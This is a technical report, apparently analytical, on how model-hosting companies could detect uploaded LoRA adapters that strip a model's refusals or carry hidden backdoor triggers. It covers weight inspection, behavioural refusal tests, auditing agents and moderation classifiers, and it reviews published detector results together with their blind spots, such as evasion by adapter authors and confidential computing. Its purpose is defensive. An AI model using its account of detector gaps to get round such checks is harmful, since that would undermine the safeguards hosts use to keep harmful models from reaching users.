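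The security tester has a harder time complying. The bank's permission makes the attack lawful, but it doesn't lift the host's bans on particular kinds of content. Cloudflare's customers promise that their content is free of malicious code, and Cloudflare counts the model's outputs as customer content. If the adapted model writes a working exploit, the tester has apparently broken that promise. A fake phishing email is a problem under Thinking Machines' rules because it is deceptive by design. Weights & Biases defines malicious code more narrowly, as code that would damage or disrupt its own service, data or systems, so an exploit for the bank's server might fall outside the ban.

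A careful tester would first ask the host for written permission, which the contracts allow for. An enterprise agreement with Thinking Machines overrides its standard terms, as does an order form at W&B. Together AI's order forms can also expand what a customer may do. None of these agreements would grant permission under Meta's or Google's model licences, so the tester would do better to choose a model under Apache 2.0 or MIT.

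The fraud service breaks every host's rules with or without the adapter, and a host can suspend the account immediately once it knows what the service sells. At upload, however, the host sees three identical files, so even a perfect test for missing refusals would give the same result for all three. The terms of Together AI, Thinking Machines, Cloudflare and W&B don't specify what the host should do after that result. The host could ask each customer what the adapter is for, but the fraud service could lie and claim to be a novelist.

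ConductAtlas quotes a Fireworks AI clause under which the company could end service to any of the three customers without notice, "with or without cause". The company would not have to prove fraud, but the novelist and the tester have no assurance that it will accept their work.

### What is known about enforcement

Outsiders know very little about how often anyone enforces these rules. In a 2023 survey of ten leading model developers, all ten published the uses they permitted, restricted and prohibited. Only three disclosed how they enforced those rules, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them, according to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024). These figures are old and cover model developers, which may behave differently from companies that host other people's models.

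*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) treats these policies as a form of self-regulation by developers. A use policy can be part of a contract, whereas a model card may list unsuitable uses without binding anyone. The paper discusses both the difficulty of enforcing the policies and the harm that enforcing them too strictly could cause. For example, a host that applied every ban on malware literally would turn away security testers who use malware to find and fix weaknesses.

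None of the five hosts appears to have published how many adapters it has rejected, how many customers it has suspended over one, or whether missing refusals were ever the reason. The hosts may regularly remove adapters that don't refuse requests, or they may never have looked for them. A suspended customer might not know the reason either, since Fireworks AI can act without giving one and Cloudflare can act without notice.

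## Can a host tell from the adapter file that it removes refusals?

A host could probably recognize some refusal-removing adapters from the file, but nobody has shown that this works reliably. An adapter file stores the exact change a customer wants to make to the base model as a set of numbers, and researchers have written programs that recognize some kinds of change from those numbers alone. Their best results are for language adapters with hidden triggers and image adapters trained on particular subjects. Nobody appears to have published a detector built and tested for language-model adapters that remove refusals.

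In weight inspection, a host assesses an adapter from its weights, without running the model. This takes little computing and no test prompts, and the host already has the adapter and the base model.

### How to read an adapter's strongest changes

The two matrices in the file, A and B, reveal little separately. Doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves their product unchanged, so two files with different numbers can have exactly the same effect. An inspector therefore first computes the weight change, ΔW = (α/r)BA.

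The next step is a singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits the change into separate parts and ranks them by strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

- σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values. They give the strength of each part, with the largest first. An adapter of rank r has at most r of them above zero.
- v₁ is a right singular vector, a list of numbers with length 1. It is the input pattern to which the first part responds.
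- u₁ is a left singular vector, also with length 1. It is the pattern that the first part adds to the output.
- The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that u₁v₁ᵀ is a matrix of the same shape as ΔW.

The u vectors are all at right angles to one another, and so are the v vectors.

Take a tiny adapter with α/r = 1. B has the rows (3, 0.8) and (4, −0.6), and A has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). Their product has the rows (6, 0.8) and (8, −0.6). The SVD gives two parts:

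- σ₁ = 10, u₁ = (0.6, 0.8), v₁ = (1, 0)
- σ₂ = 1, u₂ = (0.8, −0.6), v₂ = (0, 1)

For an input of (1, 0), the adapter adds (6, 8) to the output, which has length 10, but for an input of (0, 1) it adds only (0.8, −0.6), which has length 1. The adapter therefore does little besides add the pattern (0.6, 0.8) when the first input number is large.

Inspectors often summarize the singular values with a few statistics. The table compares the tiny adapter with another of about the same overall size that has two equally strong parts.

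| Statistic | Singular values 10 and 1 | Singular values 7.1 and 7.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall size (square root of the sum of squares) | 10.05 | 10.04 |
| Largest value as a share of the sum | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Largest square as a share of the sum of squares | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Entropy (higher when the change is more evenly spread) | 0.30 | 0.69 |

The calculation takes little compute even for a large model. For a rank-16 adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a standard shortcut gives the same singular values from a 16 by 16 matrix.

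The directions of the weight changes can reveal more than their sizes. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) compared fine-tuned models with their base models and found that the strongest left singular vectors of the weight difference correspond to behaviours added in training. In popular chat models, it found directions linked to mathematical problem solving, emoji, and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. But each direction is an unlabelled list of thousands of numbers, so an inspector needs examples or test text to find out which behaviour it corresponds to.

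### Adapters with hidden triggers

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, February 2026) describes a detector that uses only the file to find backdoored adapters like the one in Red Hat's demonstration. The paper reports tests on three models with two to three billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The trigger for the hidden behaviour was either the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and it appeared in 1% to 5% of the training examples.

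For each of four attention matrices in one layer, the detector computes five statistics: the largest singular value, the overall size, the largest value's share of the sum, the entropy, and a measure of how extreme the matrix's largest entries are. A simple classifier turns the resulting 20 numbers into a score. The researchers calibrated a separate classifier for each model on 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters.

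For all three models, the classifier correctly labeled all 50 new harmless adapters and all 50 new backdoored ones. Size was the least informative statistic. The statistics on concentration and extreme entries worked better, although the best one differed from model to model.

A perfect score on 50 harmless adapters is not conclusive, because a detector that wrongly flags 6% of harmless adapters would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes on a sample that small. The test adapters also used the same triggers as the calibration adapters and drew on the same collections of harmless training data. They changed a single layer, whereas customers' adapters often change every layer.

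### Watching an adapter while it runs

Some evidence appears only when the model processes a prompt. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, introduced a detector in August 2026 that reads an adapter's internal activity at run time. It looks at the short list of numbers that A produces for each token, before B expands it, and searches for sudden spikes. For each matrix, the score is

s = M × ln(1 + M/m)

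where M is the highest activity at any token in the prompt and m is the average over all its tokens. A spike of 8 against an average of 2 scores 12.9, while steady activity of 8 scores 5.5.

Before the adapter goes into service, LoRAScan runs 40 ordinary prompts through it. It selects the 5% of adapted matrices whose scores vary least and sets a limit on their average score. Later, it rejects any prompt that pushes this average above the limit. This takes about 12 seconds of preparation per adapter and 30 milliseconds per prompt.

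In tests on 75 backdoored adapters for five models, LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of prompts with a trigger and accepted 96.59% of prompts without one. At that rate, a customer who sent 10,000 ordinary prompts a day would have about 340 rejected. Obidov and colleagues note that platform operators can run LoRAScan because they can see the adapter's activity. But the adapter has to stay separate from the base model, so the method wouldn't work on a host that had merged the two and kept only the merged model.

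LoRAScan can catch a backdoor without knowing the trigger, but it wouldn't catch an adapter that removes refusals all the time. It compares each prompt with the adapter's normal behaviour, which for such an adapter includes answering harmful requests. In the experiments, adapted versions of a DeepSeek model complied with 24.65% of harmful requests that had no trigger, with or without LoRAScan running. Obidov and colleagues designed LoRAScan to block backdoors and leave the model's other behaviour alone.

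### Image adapters and forbidden content

Testing whether an image adapter produces child sexual abuse material (CSAM) could mean generating it, which may be a crime, so researchers have a special reason to inspect these adapters without running them. In July 2026, Africa, Heine and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute proposed a method that needs only the adapter file, in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*. They never trained or tested CSAM adapters, and instead used the apparent age of people in harmless images as a legal stand-in.

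Researchers trained 300 adapters on synthetic faces of children, youths or adults. For each adapter, they took the strongest left singular vector from each of several matrices and joined these vectors into one list. They then trained a simple classifier on the lists. It achieved an AUROC of 0.993, where AUROC is the chance that a random member of the target group scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect classifier would give 1.

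The age classifier didn't confidently assign any of 627 adapters for unrelated subjects, such as birds and textures, to an age group. Rescaling the adapters or storing them at lower precision hardly affected the results, because neither changes the direction of the strongest part much. In a broader test with seven subject categories, classifying by direction scored 0.979, compared with 0.850 for size alone.

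These results show that an adapter's weights can reveal its subject. They don't show how well the method would find real CSAM adapters, which combine children with sexual content. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) tested real ones in *Evaluation without Generation*, with access through authorized organizations, and reported detecting them reliably. Their method feeds random noise into the adapted model and reads its internal activity without producing an image, so it needs the base model as well as the adapter file.

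They also found that a classifier inspecting weights can learn to recognize particular training datasets. This partly explains why a classifier that used the raw weights outperformed their own method in some tests on adult content. A detector for missing refusals could have the same problem, recognizing adapters trained on one popular set of harmful examples but missing those trained on another.

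### Why these results don't transfer directly

Backdoor detectors look for signs of a narrow, triggered rule added to an otherwise ordinary adapter. An adapter that removes refusals has no trigger to find because it affects every request. The change may be the adapter's whole purpose or a side effect of training for something else.

The image method doesn't fit the problem well either. It detects subjects that an adapter adds, such as faces of a certain age. An adapter that removes refusals may add no subject, since the base model already has the knowledge needed to answer.

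Unlike child-safety researchers, hosts can generally make examples of what they want to detect, because training a model to stop refusing is not in itself comparable to producing CSAM. A host could train hundreds of adapters that remove refusals by different methods, add hundreds of harmless ones, and calibrate a detector on both.

### The closest studies of missing refusals

One small experiment comes close to testing this. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) studied 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B. Ten were ordinary. Eight came from training that rewarded the harmful answer in each pair, and six from training that rewarded the less helpful one. The others included ten that Paul built by calculation, writing a chosen direction directly into the matrices.

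A classifier based on the SVD perfectly separated the ordinary adapters from the altered ones, though the test set contained only 11 adapters. Direction again mattered most. Of 330 harmful requests, the adapters trained to prefer harmful answers complied with 26.6% on average, compared with 11.2% for the ordinary ones. Their training weakened refusals but fell short of the near-total removal that other methods achieve.

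Two further results make the detector look less useful for screening. It flagged the adapters trained to be unhelpful, although they complied with only 15.3% of harmful requests. A host using it would therefore flag unusual training whether or not that training had affected refusals. When Paul trained the classifier on one kind of altered adapter and tested it on the calculated kind, AUROC fell to 0, so the classifier ranked every calculated adapter as healthier than every trained one. This result may overstate the problem, because the calculated adapters were broken and produced only gibberish.

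Paul's adapters also changed only the query and value matrices in attention. Abliteration usually changes the matrices that write each layer's results back into the model's running state, so a host would have to inspect those too.

The simplest form of such an edit should be easy to recognize. Arditi and colleagues removed refusals by deleting one direction from what these matrices write. The resulting change has only one nonzero singular value, and its left singular vector is the refusal direction, up to sign. A host could find the refusal direction by comparing its base model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, then compute the cosine between that direction and the adapter's left singular vector. The cosine is 1 or −1 if the two lie on the same line. Two unrelated directions of 4,096 numbers typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero, so a match would stand out.

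Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, tested a related idea on complete models, comparing 57 that had lost their refusals with 37 that people had fine-tuned or merged for harmless reasons. For each model, Hurtado subtracted its weights from those of a trusted base model and measured how much of the difference lay in its strongest part. This is the "largest square" statistic in the table above, averaged over many matrices.

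| Method | AUROC | Refusal-free models flagged | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 0.90 | 90% | 22% |
| Weights only, on model families left out of calibration | not given | 72% | 11% |
| Weights plus internal activity on test prompts | 0.95 | 93% | 14% |
| Both, on model families left out of calibration | not given | 90% | 11% |

A host can't use the weight statistic to tell whether an adapter removes refusals or adds them. Hurtado tested a model trained to refuse more thoroughly, as someone might do to make it safer, and the statistic took its highest possible value. Checking whether the change lined up with the refusal direction didn't help, because training a model to refuse changes the same direction.

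A detector that measures how concentrated a weight change is in one direction would probably work less well on LoRA adapters than on complete models. Full fine-tuning can spread a change over thousands of directions, so a change concentrated in one looks suspicious. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 directions whatever its purpose, and a rank-one adapter always gets the maximum concentration score. A detector for adapters would have to rely more on the direction of the strongest changes.

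Trained adapters may not show the familiar direction either. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) tested a scanner that measures how clearly a model separates harmful from harmless prompts internally. The scanner classified 10 of 14 models correctly. One model that its publisher had fine-tuned to be uncensored complied with almost every harmful request, yet its internal activity looked normal. The scanner measured activity, not weights, but the case shows that a model can stop refusing and still have the internal signal that researchers associate with refusal.

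### A warning about failed repairs

A host might prefer to repair an adapter instead of rejecting it. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) tested a repair on adapters that had removed refusals, deleting the two strongest parts of the change in each matrix. With one training setup, four models then refused between 76% and 100% of test prompts. The repair worked less well on Llama-3.1-8B after ordinary changes to the training, such as running it for longer.

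The researchers then tested whether a defender could use the singular values to predict that a repair would fail. Their detector measured how evenly each change was spread. They calibrated it on 75 harmless adapters for Llama-3.1-8B, setting the threshold to flag 5% of harmless adapters. It flagged only 3 of 14 failed repairs.

All 14 adapters had removed refusals, but 11 of them fell within the normal range for harmless adapters on this statistic. A host that relied on it alone would have let those 11 through. The count included only adapters that the repair had failed to fix, so it doesn't show that weight inspection finds 3 in 14 refusal-removing adapters in general.

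A determined adapter author who knows how any of these detectors works may be able to evade it.

### What a detector would do with 10,000 uploads

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when most uploads are harmless. Suppose a host receives 10,000 adapters, of which 200 remove refusals. Its detector flags 90% of the adapters that remove refusals (its recall) and 5% of the others (its false-positive rate). The host would then see 180 correct flags and 490 false alarms.

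- It flags 180 of the 200 refusal-removing adapters and misses 20.
- It also flags 5% of the 9,800 harmless ones, which is 490.
- Of the 670 flags, 180 are right, or 27%.

In general, the share of flags that are right is

pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

where p is the share of uploads that remove refusals, R is the recall and F is the false-positive rate. No host has published p, and it makes a large difference.

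| Assumptions, for 10,000 uploads | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 remove refusals; 5% false positives | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 20 remove refusals; 5% false positives | 18 | 499 | 3% |
| 2,000 remove refusals; 5% false positives | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 200 remove refusals; 11% false positives, as in Hurtado's combined method on new families | 180 | 1,078 | 14% |
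| 200 remove refusals; 22% false positives, as in Hurtado's weights-only method | 180 | 2,156 | 8% |

*Recall is 90% in every row.*

If 200 of the uploaded adapters removed refusals, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1.8% for half the flags to be correct. None of the tests described here included enough harmless adapters from real customers to establish a rate that low.

A host therefore shouldn't automatically reject flagged adapters, because in the first example it would turn away almost three innocent customers for each correct rejection. Flags are more useful for deciding what to review. At half an hour and $25 per adapter, reviewing 670 flagged adapters would take 335 hours and cost $16,750, compared with 5,000 hours and $250,000 for all 10,000 uploads.

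Instead of inspecting weights, a host can ask the adapted model harmful questions. At the earlier estimate of 20 seconds per adapter, sending a hundred test prompts to each of the 10,000 adapters would take about 56 hours on one GPU. Since that is practical, weight inspection may be most useful as a second check, particularly for an adapter that gives harmless responses to the test prompts but has an unusual file.

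### Hashes, names and model cards

As a simpler check, hosts could extend the format validation they already run by comparing each upload's hash with those of known refusal-removing adapters. This takes almost no compute, and a match is almost certainly correct. It would catch a customer who downloaded a well-known public adapter and uploaded it unchanged.

Hash matching finds only exact copies. As Messenger notes, a hash no longer matches after someone converts a model to another format or stores it at lower precision, and people often do both for legitimate reasons. Hash matching also can't find an adapter that nobody has listed, such as one a customer trained at home.

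The SVD might allow more flexible matching. Africa and colleagues found that an image adapter's strongest directions barely changed after rescaling or a loss of precision. If the same is true of language adapters, a host could store the directions of known refusal-removing adapters and look for uploads that nearly match. This is easier than recognizing missing refusals in an unfamiliar adapter. Hosts could get examples from Hugging Face, where Messenger cites a count of 8,608 repositories containing models with modified safety training. Many are complete models, but a host could subtract the base model's weights to obtain the change.

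An adapter's name and model card (the description its author publishes with it) help a host only when the author is open about what the adapter does. The customer can change both before uploading, so a harmless name or description doesn't prove that the adapter leaves refusals intact.

Adapter descriptions are often incomplete even when nobody is hiding anything. Africa and colleagues examined 63,288 image adapters on a large model-sharing platform. Only 21% had detailed records of their training settings and data. Another 45% came from software that recorded little more than the base model, the amount of training and one trigger word.

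Even an accurate label may not show whether a model refuses harmful requests. Messenger's collection included Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a standard chat model with an ordinary label, which complied with 95% of the harmful test requests. An adapter for that model would have few refusals to remove. A host therefore has to compare the adapted model with the base model before it can attribute harmful compliance to the adapter.

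### Adapters that the host cannot read

Confidential computing can prevent a host from inspecting an adapter's weights. It uses special hardware to keep a program's memory private, even from the company that owns the machine. Businesses have good reasons to want this privacy, because an adapter can be expensive to train and can contain information from private data.

In November 2026, Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, described a working system for LoRA adapters. It runs the model in a protected environment created by Intel processors:

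1. The adapter's owner encrypts the file and places it in the cloud company's storage.
2. The protected environment produces a signed report of the software it is running, a process called remote attestation.
3. The owner checks the report and, if satisfied, sends the decryption key over a connection that ends inside the environment.
4. The environment decrypts the adapter and attaches it to a public base model.
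5. The end user's software makes its own check before sending a prompt, and receives the answer over an encrypted connection.

The cloud company provides the machine but can't read the adapter, the prompts or the answers. In 400 test dialogues, the protected service produced the same text as ordinary inference in the same environment and took about 0.9% longer. That comparison doesn't measure the overhead of the protected environment itself. The system also ran on CPUs instead of GPUs and served one fixed adapter, so it is very different from a service that switches among thousands. An earlier design from 2025, LoRATEE, keeps private adapters in protected memory while a GPU runs most of the base model's computation, but its tests used simulated protection.

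On a system like this, the host couldn't run an SVD on the adapter, compare the decrypted file with a list of hashes, or watch for spikes in the adapter's activity. It would know only that a customer was running an approved program with some adapter. It also couldn't moderate the traffic from outside, because the text is encrypted.

A host could still screen adapters inside the protected environment by requiring the approved software to include a program that reads the decrypted adapter and reports only whether it passed. The adapter's owner could examine that program before releasing the key, and attestation would prove to the host that it was running. Li, Ma and Yan didn't build such a check, and they treat the cloud company as a possible attacker. A host that offered confidential serving without such a check would lose its ability to find out what its customers' adapters do.

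## What can a host learn by testing the adapted model and watching its traffic?

A host can test for less than a dollar whether an adapted model still refuses plainly harmful requests. Finding out why a model has stopped refusing is harder, because training on harmless data can also weaken refusals. A short test can miss behaviour that appears only under special conditions. Once the adapter is in service, the host can check requests and answers with a moderation classifier that runs separately, so the adapter can't disable it.

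### A refusal test and what it costs

A behavioural test has four steps:

1. The host attaches the adapter to the base model and confirms that it is active.
2. It sends the adapted model a fixed set of harmful and harmless prompts.
3. A judge, usually another language model, labels each answer as a refusal or not.
4. The host compares the refusal rates with the base model's, which it has to measure only once.

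The comparison matters because open-weight models differ widely in how often they give harmful answers before any fine-tuning. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) gave 1,840 harmful prompts to several unmodified models. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 5% of them, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did so for 27%.

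A host could run a test of realistic size by copying the one in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026), which used 420 harmful and 350 harmless prompts on a rank-16 adapter. If each prompt has 50 tokens and each answer has 200, the 770 exchanges total 192,500 tokens.

| Step | Tokens | Assumed price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adapted 8-billion-parameter model answers | 192,500 | $0.20 | $0.04 |
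| A small judge reads the exchanges | 192,500 | $0.20 | $0.04 |
| Or a large commercial model judges them | 192,500 | $3 | $0.58 |

At the speed of Punica's 2023 server, the answers would take about two and a half minutes on one GPU. A model that wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer would use about nine times as many tokens.

The host can detect smaller changes if it tests more prompts. Suppose the refusal rate on harmful prompts falls from 95% to 90%. With 420 prompts, the margin of error on that difference is about 3.5 percentage points, so the drop is probably real. With 100 prompts, the margin is about 7 points, so the same drop could be due to chance. A hundred prompts are still enough to detect an adapter that removes nearly all refusals.

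Searching answers for phrases such as "I can't help" would take less compute than using a judge, but *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* warns that this undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, which may phrase them differently. A host that relied on this search would wrongly flag harmless adapters that had only changed the model's style.

These invented results show how a host might read the two rates together:

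| Model | Refuses harmful prompts | Refuses harmless prompts | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 95% | 6% | Starting point |
| Adapter A | 94% | 5% | Refusals intact |
| Adapter B | 3% | 0% | Refusals gone |
| Adapter C | 70% | 3% | Refusals weaker, perhaps by accident |
| Adapter D | 99% | 60% | Refuses far too much |
| Adapter E | 3% | 0% | Replies to every prompt with a single letter |

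Adapters B and E have the same refusal rates, but only B gives anyone useful help with a crime.

### Auditing agents

A fixed list of prompts can't find behaviour that appears only after a trigger or a particular instruction, but an auditing agent, a language model that plans its own investigation, might. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent. It could read the training data, question the original and fine-tuned models side by side, run 330 standard harmful prompts, adapt those prompts to a suspected attack, and write code. It then gave the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10.

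The agent audited 13 fine-tuned versions of OpenAI models, eight from published attacks and five from harmless training. It audited each one 20 times with each set of tools, for more than 1,400 audits in total. With every tool available, it detected the attacks in 56.2% of audits at a false-positive rate of 1%.

A host that receives a finished adapter doesn't have the training data, so the first two rows of this table are closest to its position:

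| What the agent could use | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Its own questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard harmful prompts | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, questions and standard prompts | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Training data, questions and adapted prompts | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries of the training data | 4.2% | 59.5% |
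| The same, plus code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The low rates in the first two rows are a better guide to how often a host would catch an adapter whose author had tried to hide what it does than to how often it would catch refusal-removing adapters in general. The attacks in this study were hard cases, and many of the models looked fairly safe until someone asked in the right way. One model apologized, called the request harmful, and then answered it, which a search for refusal phrases would have counted as a refusal. A model that answers everything would fail the standard prompts at once.

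The false-positive rates are based on only 100 audits of harmless models for each set of tools, so 1% means one false alarm and 5% means five. In the row with 4.2% detection, accepting four more false alarms raised detection to 59.5%. Some of the false alarms had a basis. For example, the model trained on Kashmiri occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very helpful or coherent. Egler and colleagues note that a strong enough auditor can get even a harmless model to misbehave.

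An audit using only the training data and questions took about 24 turns and cost about $1. An eleventh agent given the results of ten such audits detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent. This costs more than $10 per adapter, so a host would probably save it for uploads that had already raised suspicion.

### Comparing the two models more broadly

Hosts can also look for changes without the training data by comparing how the two models begin their answers. For each prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compares these probabilities before and after fine-tuning over a set of tasks, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

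JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

- P and Q are the base and fine-tuned models' probabilities for the next token.
- M is the average of P and Q.
- Σ adds up the results for all possible tokens.

The divergence is 0 if the two models assign the same probabilities to the next token and 0.69 if they have no likely token in common. Suppose the base model starts its reply to a harmful request with "I" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, and the adapter reverses these probabilities. The divergence is then 0.37, which would stand out.

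The method then compares full answers on the tasks that changed most. In tests on more than 200 models, it raised few false alarms and found the tasks on which poisoned training data had made a model produce biased content. It wasn't built to find missing refusals, and according to the paper, changes from harmless fine-tuning are hard to tell from those caused by poisoning.

Tests of a model's answers can also miss a small amount of harmful training. In *CANARY* (2026), researchers mixed harmful medical advice into a model's training data and tested its answers using 30 prompts. The test first gave a signal when 7.5% of the data was harmful, and only four answers were harmful at that level. Neither a harmless change of persona nor random text produced any harmful answers.

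### Harmless training can weaken refusals too

Refusal tests are hard to interpret mainly because a customer can weaken refusals without trying to. Two teams trained adapters for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems that contains nothing harmful. Both measured more harmful answers afterward, though they differed greatly on how many.

| Base model and training | Study | Harmful answers after training |
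|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Vishnubhotla and colleagues | 6.9% (5.1% before) |
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | Vishnubhotla and colleagues | 8.5% (27.0% before) |
| Qwen3 8B, GSM8K | Vishnubhotla and colleagues | 7.0% (6.8% before) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Asif and Mohammadi Amiri | 34% to 39% |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | Asif and Mohammadi Amiri | 39% to 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ten harmful examples | Asif and Mohammadi Amiri | 69% to 75% |

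The higher figures come from *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026), which used three other sets of harmful prompts and a different measure of success. In one of its experiments, the unmodified Llama model was at about 7%, so the model's starting point doesn't explain the gap. Training on medical questions and on general instructions gave results similar to training on GSM8K.

Training length may explain part of it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmful answers generally increased during the first one or two passes through the training data and then decreased. Their GSM8K figures come from the version that solved the most problems, which was often a late one. A customer who trained on the same data but stopped early might upload a less safe adapter.

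Harmless training can make a model refuse more often. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), ordinary LoRA training raised the refusal rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 82% to 95%.

A host therefore can't reuse a pass mark from one study with different prompts or a different judge. It would have to train some harmless adapters for each base model and run them through its own test to see how much refusal rates normally vary. A near-total loss of refusals would then be strong grounds for suspicion, since mathematics training didn't cause one in either study. The host could infer little about intent from a moderate loss, because it could come from training on school mathematics or from a partly successful attempt to remove refusals.

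The host may not need to know the customer's intent before it acts, since an accidental loss can produce the same harmful answers as a deliberate one. It could warn the customer about a moderate loss, hold back an adapter with a near-total loss for review, and check the traffic in both cases. Many customers would probably welcome the warning.

### Why safety scores need capability scores beside them

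A broken model can score badly on safety without being dangerous. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also trained adapters on ARC, multiple-choice science questions with single-letter answers. One model then answered many harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard, Meta's moderation classifier, labelled many of those letters unsafe. The adapter with the highest accuracy on ARC appeared to raise Qwen3 4B's rate of harmful answers from 27% to 49%.

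They recommend always measuring perplexity alongside safety. Perplexity is a rough check of whether text is coherent:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the answer, and pᵢ is the probability that a separate language model gives to token i. If that model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Higher values mean less predictable text, which is often nonsense. The researchers used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so the check takes very little compute.

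They argue more broadly that researchers should choose training settings by how well the model learns its task and only then compare safety. Otherwise a method can look safe because it barely changed the model, or unsafe because it ruined the model. A host usually doesn't know what task an adapter is for, but it can add general questions to its test. An adapter that makes the model stop refusing but preserves its abilities deserves more attention than one that makes it produce gibberish.

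The choice of prompts can also reverse a result. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B gave far fewer harmful answers than before on one set of harmful prompts and more on another. An adapter could therefore pass one host's test and fail another's even if both hosts run their tests correctly. A host that counts every non-refusal as harmful will overstate the danger, because a model can respond to a dangerous question with a safe explanation.

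### Moderation classifiers

A moderation classifier can check requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the end user. The customer's adapter doesn't change the classifier's weights, so the classifier works the same way however often the adapted model refuses requests. One classifier can serve every customer on the machine.

Published error rates vary widely, even for the same classifier:

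| Classifier | Test | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Karne, bluntly worded requests | 94% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | *Safety-Flag*, several benchmarks | 65.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Karne, bluntly worded requests | 99% | 1% |
| WildGuard 7B | *Safety-Flag* | 89.1% | 13.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | *Safety-Flag* | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Medical requests | Over 98% | 6.4% |
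| ShieldGemma 2B | Medical requests | Over 98% | 1.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Medical requests | 46% | Almost none |

The medical results come from *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026). *Safety-Flag* (2026) averages over several benchmarks. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) adjusted every classifier to flag 1% of ordinary requests.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), the largest of these comparisons, covered 33 moderation systems. The best ones detected 93% to 96% of harmful content, and specialized classifiers were about five times as fast as general-purpose models with similar detection rates. The test left out borderline requests, so a host should expect worse results on real traffic. It also included harmful answers, which matter most when a model's own refusals have failed.

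Karne's main finding, however, is that on ordinary models all seven monitors in the main tests caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered. Many of their catches were therefore redundant, because the model refused those requests anyway.

Those successes are no longer redundant for a model without refusals. Google's Gemma 4 31B, the main model in Karne's study, answered only 12 of the 647 bluntly worded requests. A version without refusals might answer nearly all of them, but a good classifier would block most. The classifier would be less effective against harmful requests that the original model answered, so adding one probably brings the service back towards the base model's level of safety, but not much beyond it. Karne also trained Qwen3Guard on additional examples, which raised its detection rate from 24% to 89% on the requests that the model answered.

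Checks that look at one sample at a time have a demonstrated limit, because items that are harmless individually can be harmful in combination.

Classifiers also can't distinguish users who have a good reason to ask from those who don't, so they may block a bank's authorized security tester as readily as a fraudster. A host could relax blocking in some categories for customers whose work it has verified, which would be easier than giving each of them a different model.

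### The computing cost of a classifier

Processing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each of the model's parameters. The extra computing is therefore approximately

extra share = (N_c × T_c) / (N_m × T_m)

- N_c and N_m are the numbers of parameters in the classifier and the served model.
- T_c and T_m are the numbers of tokens that each one processes.

Take a request of 500 tokens and an answer of 300. The served model processes 800 tokens. A classifier that checks the request first, then rereads it together with the answer, processes 1,300. Checking only at the end takes 800. (The classifier's own short instructions are the same every time, so the server can store its work on them.)

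| Classifier | Checks | Extra computing beside an 8-billion-parameter model | Beside a 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | Request, then both | 163% | 19% |
| 8 billion parameters | Once, at the end | 100% | 11% |
| 1 billion parameters | Request, then both | 20% | 2% |

The cost should rise by less than these percentages, because the served model writes its 300 tokens one after another, which uses a GPU inefficiently, while the classifier reads many tokens at once and writes only a few. But if the served model is a mixture-of-experts model, N_m counts only the parameters each token uses, so an 8-billion-parameter classifier could need more computing than the model it protects.

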